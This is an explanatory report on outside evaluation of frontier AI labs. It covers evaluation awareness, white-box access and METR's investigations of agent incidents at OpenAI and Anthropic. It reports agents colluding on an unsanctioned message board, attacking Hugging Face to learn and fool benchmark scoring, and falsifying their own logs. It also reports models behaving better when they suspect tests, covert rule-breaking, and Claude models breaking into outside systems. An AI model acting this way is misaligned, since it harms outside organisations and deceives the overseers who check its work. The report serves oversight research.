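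Suppressing one version of the direction reduced the model's remarks about being tested and moderately increased its misbehaviour, to a rate above that of the unsteered Opus 4.5 but below Sonnet 4.5's. The model became noticeably more willing to go along with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator, but misbehaviour stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, framing people for crimes and research sabotage. The experiment requires the ability to read and change the model's activations. It gave Anthropic a rough measure, which Apollo lacked, of how much the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

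The result has two readings. The ordinary tests may have made the model look harder to misuse than it is. Or the model may spot misuse partly by suspecting a trick, in which case it would be equally suspicious of real criminals and steering only disabled a useful defence. Anthropic did not choose between these readings. It also used an "activation oracle", a copy of the model trained to describe activations in plain language, to check how well the steering had worked. On the blackmail test, steering nearly eliminated the model's remarks about being tested, but the oracle still found fairly high rates of unspoken awareness. So even Anthropic, which built the model, couldn't observe how it behaves when it reliably believes the test is real.

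Later in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its methods for measuring test awareness were imperfect and that models might recognise tests more often than researchers could detect, Business Standard reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argues that companies' alignment assessments are less reliable than the companies claim, because models probably recognise the tests, testers may not draw out the models' full abilities, and models could be deliberately underperforming. Developers have always had full access to their models and have not solved these problems, so the same access would reduce but not remove an outside evaluator's uncertainty.

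### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues made the general case for giving auditors access to a model's internals two years before the Opus 4.6 tests. Three of them worked at Apollo, including its head, Marius Hobbhahn. They compared a black-box audit to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. Access to gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, lets an auditor search methodically for inputs that break a model. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on open models, then reused them. Auditors can also alter a model's internal state directly instead of searching for words that would produce the same state. If the model still behaves well, they can be more confident about how it would behave in the worst case.

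Internal access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter conservative and liberal users differently. A black-box tester can only collect conversations in which it didn't. If a classifier can't identify from the model's activations which kind of user it is talking to, the model is much less likely to be adjusting its answers. This inference depends on the classifier being able to find the information if it were there, and Casper and colleagues accept that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, remains imperfect and hard to scale up.

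Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), published on 20 May with the auditing institute AVERI, applied this argument to evaluation awareness. Apollo's main evidence came from a project with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the reasoning of the o3 model. Deleting passages in which o3 speculated about being tested raised its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Nobody can make these edits through ordinary black-box access. They show that the passages influence behaviour, but not how o3 would behave with no awareness of being tested. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn said his team didn't fully know why the edits explained only part of the behaviour, and that removing the visible reasoning might leave some hidden awareness in place.

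Apollo also cited Anthropic's work on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Using probes and a tool that puts activations into words, Anthropic found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. An evaluator who could read only the chain of thought would have missed most of it.

Apollo asked for the following:

- Outside evaluators should get the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with weaker safeguards, the relevant tools and activations as a minimum.
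- If a company steers a model to reduce its awareness during safety tests, outsiders should be able to test the steered version too.
- Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's own testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

Parity is the most useful of these demands because it doesn't require anyone to agree in advance on which methods matter. It would also have made a difference for Opus 4.6, where Anthropic could use steering and the system card mentions nothing similar for Apollo. The weakest part of the argument is Apollo's claim that evaluators must assume awareness is always present and always materially affects black-box results. Fable 5.1 cheated almost as much when told about the test, and steering left Opus 4.6's blackmail rate near zero. Apollo has an interest in wider access for evaluators, but its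 figures come largely from the developers' own experiments or from joint work with them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box testing as the minimum that an audit needs. The paper says such testing works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access and shows how the system would really behave. The last advantage is lost if a model acts differently when it spots a test, but the others remain, and black-box tests can still support limited conclusions. In July 2026 Apollo reported, on the page *Scheming research*, that it had found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own) than the models it was compared with. Comparing models avoids an absolute claim about safety, but the comparison is biased if the newer model is better at recognising the tests, as Opus 4.6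 was.

### What deeper access could leak

Developers object that each extra kind of access gives thieves another way to steal the model. A leak of weights is especially serious because the company can't take them back, and whoever holds them can remove the safety training. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid that training almost entirely. A leak caused by an evaluator's mistake would therefore put the public at risk as well as the company. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that sharing activations and gradients is risky too, since an attacker may be able to use them to reconstruct parts of a model.

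The fullest public account of these risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, and had support from Google. It lists seven threats: theft of the model, reconstruction of how the company built it, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. It also rates how much each kind of access contributes to each threat. The table gives some of the ratings; a dash means the paper gives no rating.

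| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading outputs | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing the internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |

Even queries carry some risk. Hurel and colleagues mention OpenAI's suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek queried OpenAI's models on a mass scale to help train its own. They regard the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access.

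The study acknowledges that some of its threats are hypothetical, its ratings are only indicative, and many of its examples don't involve evaluators. One concerns a former Google employee whom American prosecutors accused of stealing trade secrets, and another concerns criminals who stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier. The closest case is Meta's LLaMA model, whose weights ended up on a public file-sharing network after the company sent the model to approved outside researchers in 2023. The study also leaves out government regulators and open-weight models, so it doesn't address the companies' early fear that one government's request for weights would lead to others.

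Hurel and colleagues propose safeguards for each threat. To prevent theft, they recommend computing environments from which nobody can export anything, logs of every session, login details that expire automatically, security screening for evaluators, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. Casper and colleagues had proposed similar protections, pointing to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, who examine nuclear facilities on site. They also argued that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, since AI companies regularly hire from one another.

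Their best answer to the objection is what they call de facto white-box access, in which the weights stay on the developer's computers and the evaluator runs experiments on them through an interface. Evaluators could write and debug their code on a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one. By their account, this allows every technique that full white-box access allows, including gradient attacks, probes and fine-tuning, except copying the weights. It would have prevented Meta's leak, which happened after Meta sent the weights out. The arrangement also weakens the case for the high ratings in the table. Reading the internals counts as a high theft risk mainly because someone could copy the weights directly. Changing the internals affects users only if the altered version reaches the public, and an evaluator could fine-tune a separate copy that the developer then deletes.

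Part of the objection still holds, because even an evaluator without access to the weights might be able to reconstruct them by requesting the right combination of internal values. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which developers can contest particular requests and someone adjudicates. They describe building a flexible, complete and secure interface as an open research problem. Hardware that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner could help, but Charnock and colleagues say such tools must become more efficient and less cumbersome before companies can rely on them at scale. In its piece, Apollo says only that sensitive tests could take place in isolated environments, and leaves the details to researchers.

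The safeguards also have a drawback for evaluators. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log sessions and review patterns of queries, whereas AISI asked in 2024 for a guarantee that developers would not log its tests. Logs can show a developer an auditor's questions, and Casper and colleagues warned that a developer who knows the questions could change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. As a compromise, someone other than the developer could hold the logs and open them only after a suspected breach, though neither group proposes this.

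The security objection is therefore a good reason not to send evaluators the weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse to run their probes and steering experiments on the company's own computers. The remaining obstacles are engineers' time and the company's willingness. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outsiders still had very limited access to model internals, granted at developers' discretion.

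## Six days at OpenAI: the investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Tests before release try to predict what a model might do. In July 2026, outsiders needed OpenAI's records and staff to find out what a group of its models had already done. OpenAI had been running a benchmark of hacking skill on tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI announced that it would work with METR on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour.

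### METR's plan for investigating incidents

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a plan for investigations of this kind. It asked AI companies to keep systematic records of cases in which agents act against the intentions of their developers or users. Under the plan, independent researchers would lead investigations of the worst cases, or at least review them in depth. METR had already documented 44 cases in its *Frontier Risk Report*, including escapes from test environments, faked results and attempts by agents to cover their tracks.

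METR wanted investigators to find out which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs that had rewarded it, and judge whether the company's planned fixes would address that root cause. Knowing how agents broke into one company helps to close one security hole, but if training made the agents generally willing to cheat, a later model could do the same thing somewhere else.

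According to The Decoder, METR thought this would require extensive access. Investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, staff interviews, and permission to run automated searches of the training data for earlier incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the behaviour changes. It acknowledged that all this could take weeks or months, and said a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

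### The terms

The investigators described their terms in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk is METR's chief scientist, and Ajeya Cotra also works there. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, joined them on a contract with METR. They took no payment, in line with METR's usual rule, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free to analyse the data.

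OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July. Nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later, because OpenAI had replaced the affected system on 6 July, which erased the messages agents had left there. At the investigators' request, OpenAI shared one transcript from 26 June, and it attested that they were missing no critical steps between then and 6 July.

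The two sides also agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any attempts at concealment, any collaboration between agents, and whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The first six had close equivalents in METR's plan, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

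As a result, the benchmark was the only possible cause the investigators could examine. It gave them a substantial answer, because its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task has a strong incentive to cheat. But an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents took orders from strangers on a message board. The investigators couldn't follow this up because training was out of scope.

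| METR's plan | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents, but not the internal model behind the other 95% |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for earlier incidents | Out of scope |
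| Ablation tests for the most thorough investigations | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on the premises |

### Three visits

OpenAI first offered two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording the actions and raw reasoning of one agent, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. Late on the last day they received all 1.2 million message-board entries, which contained more than 70,000 separate messages and files. In their first draft they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how OpenAI had selected the data or how much was missing.

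OpenAI invited them back to clear this up. On 3 August they sent it a detailed proposal for a fuller set of data, but offered to proceed without it if they could state the gaps plainly. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying it would need substantial extra time to reconstruct everything they wanted.

On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators measured how much they were missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found three, and OpenAI found six after a more thorough search. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for misses, it put the true share at roughly 30%, which means that after two visits the investigators had seen less than a third of the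 activity they were supposed to explain.

OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and collected 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators returned on 15 and 16 August and repeated the test. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to a likely author.

The extra days changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their last visit that agents had falsified entries in their own logs, in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Cotra said their view of the incident changed "in big ways" over the six days, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times story in The Indian Express. She said they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the final day. If OpenAI had kept to its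 original two days, the public would have read a much less detailed account, based on a sample that nobody had checked.

Both return visits came after the investigators had described a gap in their evidence in a draft and OpenAI had seen it. A company would presumably rather supply missing data than have a published report say it was missing. If so, the investigators gained more from being able to state the limits of their evidence than from the two days they had originally negotiated.

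### What was missing

The most important gap was that the investigators could not run the internal model. OpenAI called it a "highly-persistent internal model" and said it was a research model not intended for release. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That is a defensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company. But nobody outside OpenAI could put the model in a similar situation to see whether it would do the same again, and METR had put this kind of experiment at the top of the list in its plan.

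The investigators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems. They had to request each dataset and ask staff how it had been put together. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them soon enough. The investigators therefore estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

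They could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, The Indian Express reported, but did much of the writing elsewhere. In a footnote to their published account, they say they can't be sure which agent gave a particular order because they were off the premises when they added the anecdote. In another passage, they mention searches from the first visit that they "no longer recall".

There was also more material than the three investigators could read themselves. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the average was five million, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about a month to read one transcript and more than 150 working years to read all 1,300. A few more weeks on site would have let the investigators check much more, but they would still have needed AI to do most of the reading.

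The speed at which OpenAI let the investigators use its models mattered for the same reason. OpenAI first set a limit of 40 million tokens a minute, then raised it to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. The investigators eventually ran twelve automated searches over the whole collection, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. At five million tokens per transcript, the twelve searches would take about 32 hours at the first limit and a little over three at the last. Even so, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them.

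GPT-5.6 Sol, which had made up about 5% of the agents in the incident, did the reading. Wijk and colleagues found it unreliable. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and given it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved.

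The investigators said they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, though they noticed no instance of it. Using a rival company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would presumably have been reluctant to give a competitor confidential transcripts. In November, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recalled that Greenblatt, who jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", later wrote on X that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

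### What the public could read

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also cut some context about how it had trained and used the internal model, which would help an outsider start looking for a cause.

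The investigators negotiated wording to show readers where cuts had been necessary. At the top of the report, they stated that apart from these cuts, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This gave readers some protection, because the investigators would have had to change that statement if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important and refused to let them describe it.

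OpenAI's feedback also went beyond redactions, and in response the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Two months earlier, METR had reported no change of tone after OpenAI reviewed its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Editing for tone is normal when someone with more knowledge reads a draft, and some of the changes may have made the report more accurate, but readers can't tell which changes OpenAI prompted.

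In a footnote, the investigators again cited METR's need for strong relationships with companies. They also wanted to avoid punishing a company for being open, and knew that a harsh report "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after the next serious incident. They wrote that these considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but said they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions on the questions in scope.

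This is a more direct admission than METR's general remarks about conflicts of interest, because it concerns decisions in a particular document. The investigators did not say which judgement calls they meant. Their assurance covers their conclusions on the seven questions, so it is reasonable to trust the factual findings while suspecting that a less dependent team would have written more critically about OpenAI or objected more strongly to particular cuts. The second motive, wanting to be invited back, would apply to any investigator who comes by invitation, however well funded, but not to one with a legal right of entry.

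OpenAI and the investigators published their reports on the same day, 26 August. OpenAI had received several drafts from the investigators, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* said their assessment had informed OpenAI's own analysis. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work.

### Whether it set a good precedent

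Wijk and colleagues wrote that the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation of such incidents. OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still running, shared more than a thousand transcripts with the raw reasoning intact, and twice gave them more than it had first agreed to. Its staff answered questions during an unusually busy time. OpenAI also called the collaboration an important precedent for the industry and said it would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

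The public also learned things it would probably not have learned from OpenAI alone. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) says that OpenAI's report did not give the number of agents in the attack, although the company confirmed METR's figure. Until then, it had seemed that one or two agents were responsible. OpenAI had said in July that its agents broke in to steal answers to the benchmark. The investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark scored them so that they could fool the scoring system. This motive is more worrying because it involves deceiving whoever checks the work.

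Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, which had supplied one of the three investigators, told the Times that they had covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and after 13 July they went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure. Shlegeris thought the compromise was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. OpenAI's 38-page report covered the whole two months, though in less depth than METR's 91 pages on roughly one week, so the public has only the company's account of the events Shlegeris considered most serious.

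Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected to the reason given for many of the limits. She said outside inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though those industries also care about their intellectual property. OpenAI would reply that rivals could copy a training method from a few revealing lines. The company told the Wall Street Journal that Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. But a concern about copying explains the thirty-excerpt limit and the cuts about training much better than it explains the exclusion of events after 13 July, which investigators could have studied in the same offices under the same redaction rules.

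Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the research non-profit AI Futures Project, was less concerned about the terms than about the lack of any obligation. He said a corner shop has to do more safety paperwork to sell a hot sandwich than OpenAI did to run thousands of agents. The incident gave new momentum to proposals in Congress for mandatory incident reporting.

Both views of the precedent can be right. For a first investigation within the limits METR had described, six days produced far more than the planned two would have. But another developer can now offer outsiders a chosen week, a list of agreed questions and a veto over excerpts, and say that METR praised an investigation on those terms. METR's own plan is the better standard, and by that standard no one independent of OpenAI has yet investigated the root cause of the attack.

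### The dismissals

The investigation depended almost entirely on OpenAI's staff, who collected the datasets, explained how they had built them and described their impressions of the agents. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed two of the employees who had worked on the incident, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, along with a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

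A Wall Street Journal article about the dismissals, also published by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reported that the scope of METR's work had at times caused friction inside OpenAI and that Korbak had raised concerns that METR would not get enough access. Korbak said he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

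On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team saw that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

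Balesni said OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information and said he never shares such material with reporters. Balesni had discussed with Greenblatt a proposal that companies should not build models whose reasoning humans can't read, and Greenblatt had drafted a similar one. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised the conversation and that he had removed company secrets from the text.

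The three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation for their firing. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story, Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He called the dismissals pretextual.

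Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, which she had once needed to access for her work. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

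OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason it fired them. Korbak answered that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

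Outsiders can't settle this. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, and the deleted messages can't be used as evidence for either side. Employers often have legal reasons not to publish details of a dismissal, as the blogger thezvi acknowledged while arguing that OpenAI's record made scepticism reasonable. A company can also have legitimate reasons to care which channels its staff use to talk to an investigator, especially when it is trying to find a leak. It would be easier to believe that this was OpenAI's motive if it had published rules on the subject before firing the investigation's technical contact.

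In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked for such rules, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". They also asked the company to keep its September promise to bring in outside evaluators and not to use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon it. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. thezvi pointed out that the company would have said so whether or not it was sincere, and that only an action that involved a sacrifice could persuade employees that working with outsiders was safe.

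Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is in dispute with the company, but the fear would be understandable whatever the true reason for the firings. In August, the investigators had learned how their data was selected, and what was missing from it, by asking employees who were willing to tell them. METR, which has since hired Greenblatt, declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

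## Longer access inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI

Five months before the investigators at OpenAI had to negotiate their access during a crisis, METR ran a more orderly pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report* covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents that the companies use for their own work could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission.

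### How the Frontier Risk Report worked

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also answered a questionnaire and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote each company a private report. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report on all four. The companies received a draft a week before publication and could comment on it, but they had no right to approve the text. OpenAI did have that right over the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June.

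METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

The companies also kept some protections. Until a company approved its first piece of non-public information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling the public. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information, and METR mentioned a cut only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and in some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. These terms probably helped to get four competitors to join a new process. But readers can't tell from the report which company had the weakest monitoring,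 and a company with alarming answers could have left without anyone outside knowing.

Four of the eight companies that METR lists as having published frontier safety policies did not take part: Amazon, G42, Microsoft and xAI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba did not take part either. METR does name Amazon among the companies it has worked with on pilot risk assessments, but this may refer to separate work. Because a company could leave without this being made public, it is impossible to say whether an absent company refused, was never invited or left partway through.

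### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has also let METR review the reasoning in its risk reports, which set out why the company thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic called very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, received written answers to their questions and interviewed staff. They agreed with the report's conclusion and judged the redactions justified on balance.

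METR's next review took at most nine days. On 3 March 2026, Anthropic sent it a version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR published its assessment on 12 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

The sharpest disagreement came in May, over whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. METR graded Anthropic's case on the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information, and what the company should do to reduce the risk. Anthropic had argued that the risk of the model automating research in any field was very low because it could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so they could no longer show how capable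 it was. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

METR thought the survey gave little evidence either way. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such things in surveys. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had said no, up to about 17% of its staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

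METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field supported it. Some of that evidence existed only because the model had been on sale for three months, so METR could not have reached its verdict on the same basis before release.

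METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it wrote a second review for the corrected version. It published both reviews, listed the differences and advised people to read the original, so anyone can see what the company got wrong before the reviewers intervened. METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November.

### Anthropic's incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed a problem similar to OpenAI's. In three incidents, Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned to work with METR on an independent review.

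The review led Anthropic to a fourth incident before METR reported anything. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic's staff found a set that their search had missed, which included the January incident. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly. It regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but a company's first account of an incident needs an outside check because it is written quickly and, as in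 this case, can be too favorable to the company's model.

Anthropic's agreement with METR lasts eight weeks. It lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. At OpenAI, the investigators had six days and a fixed window of dates. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but the agreement requires both sides to consent to an extension.

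### The September promises

That month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that evaluators should work inside AI companies and be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

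At the end of the month, President Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included independent evaluation among its four safety measures. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it did not specify how to carry out the evaluations. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in which evaluators set out their own minimum conditions, including control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

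The negotiations were harder than the public statements suggested. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. They worried that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and the parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators work. By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

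The fear of leaks has some basis. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, its public-facing systems were probed. METR believes nothing sensitive was taken, but an organisation that holds several companies' secrets is an obvious target.

### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced the deepest arrangement so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions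 in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what was removed.

Under these terms, evaluators no longer have to request every dataset, and they can now tell readers when they think a company has cut too much. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report, presumably this one, made people in the field ask how close the top companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

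Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding architecture, the design of the model itself, matters most for safety. According to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, Anthropic thinks this information carries a high risk of leaking. But the three researchers OpenAI dismissed feared architectures that would make models harder to understand. If Anthropic adopted such a design, METR's staff might notice that the chain of thought was shorter or less informative, but they would probably not learn why, or hear about the design while the company was still deciding whether to use it.

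Most evaluators get much less access than METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has placed SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the top tier. Anthropic told Reuters that it wants to approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work and the two sides build a relationship.

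### OpenAI's pilot and its November agreements

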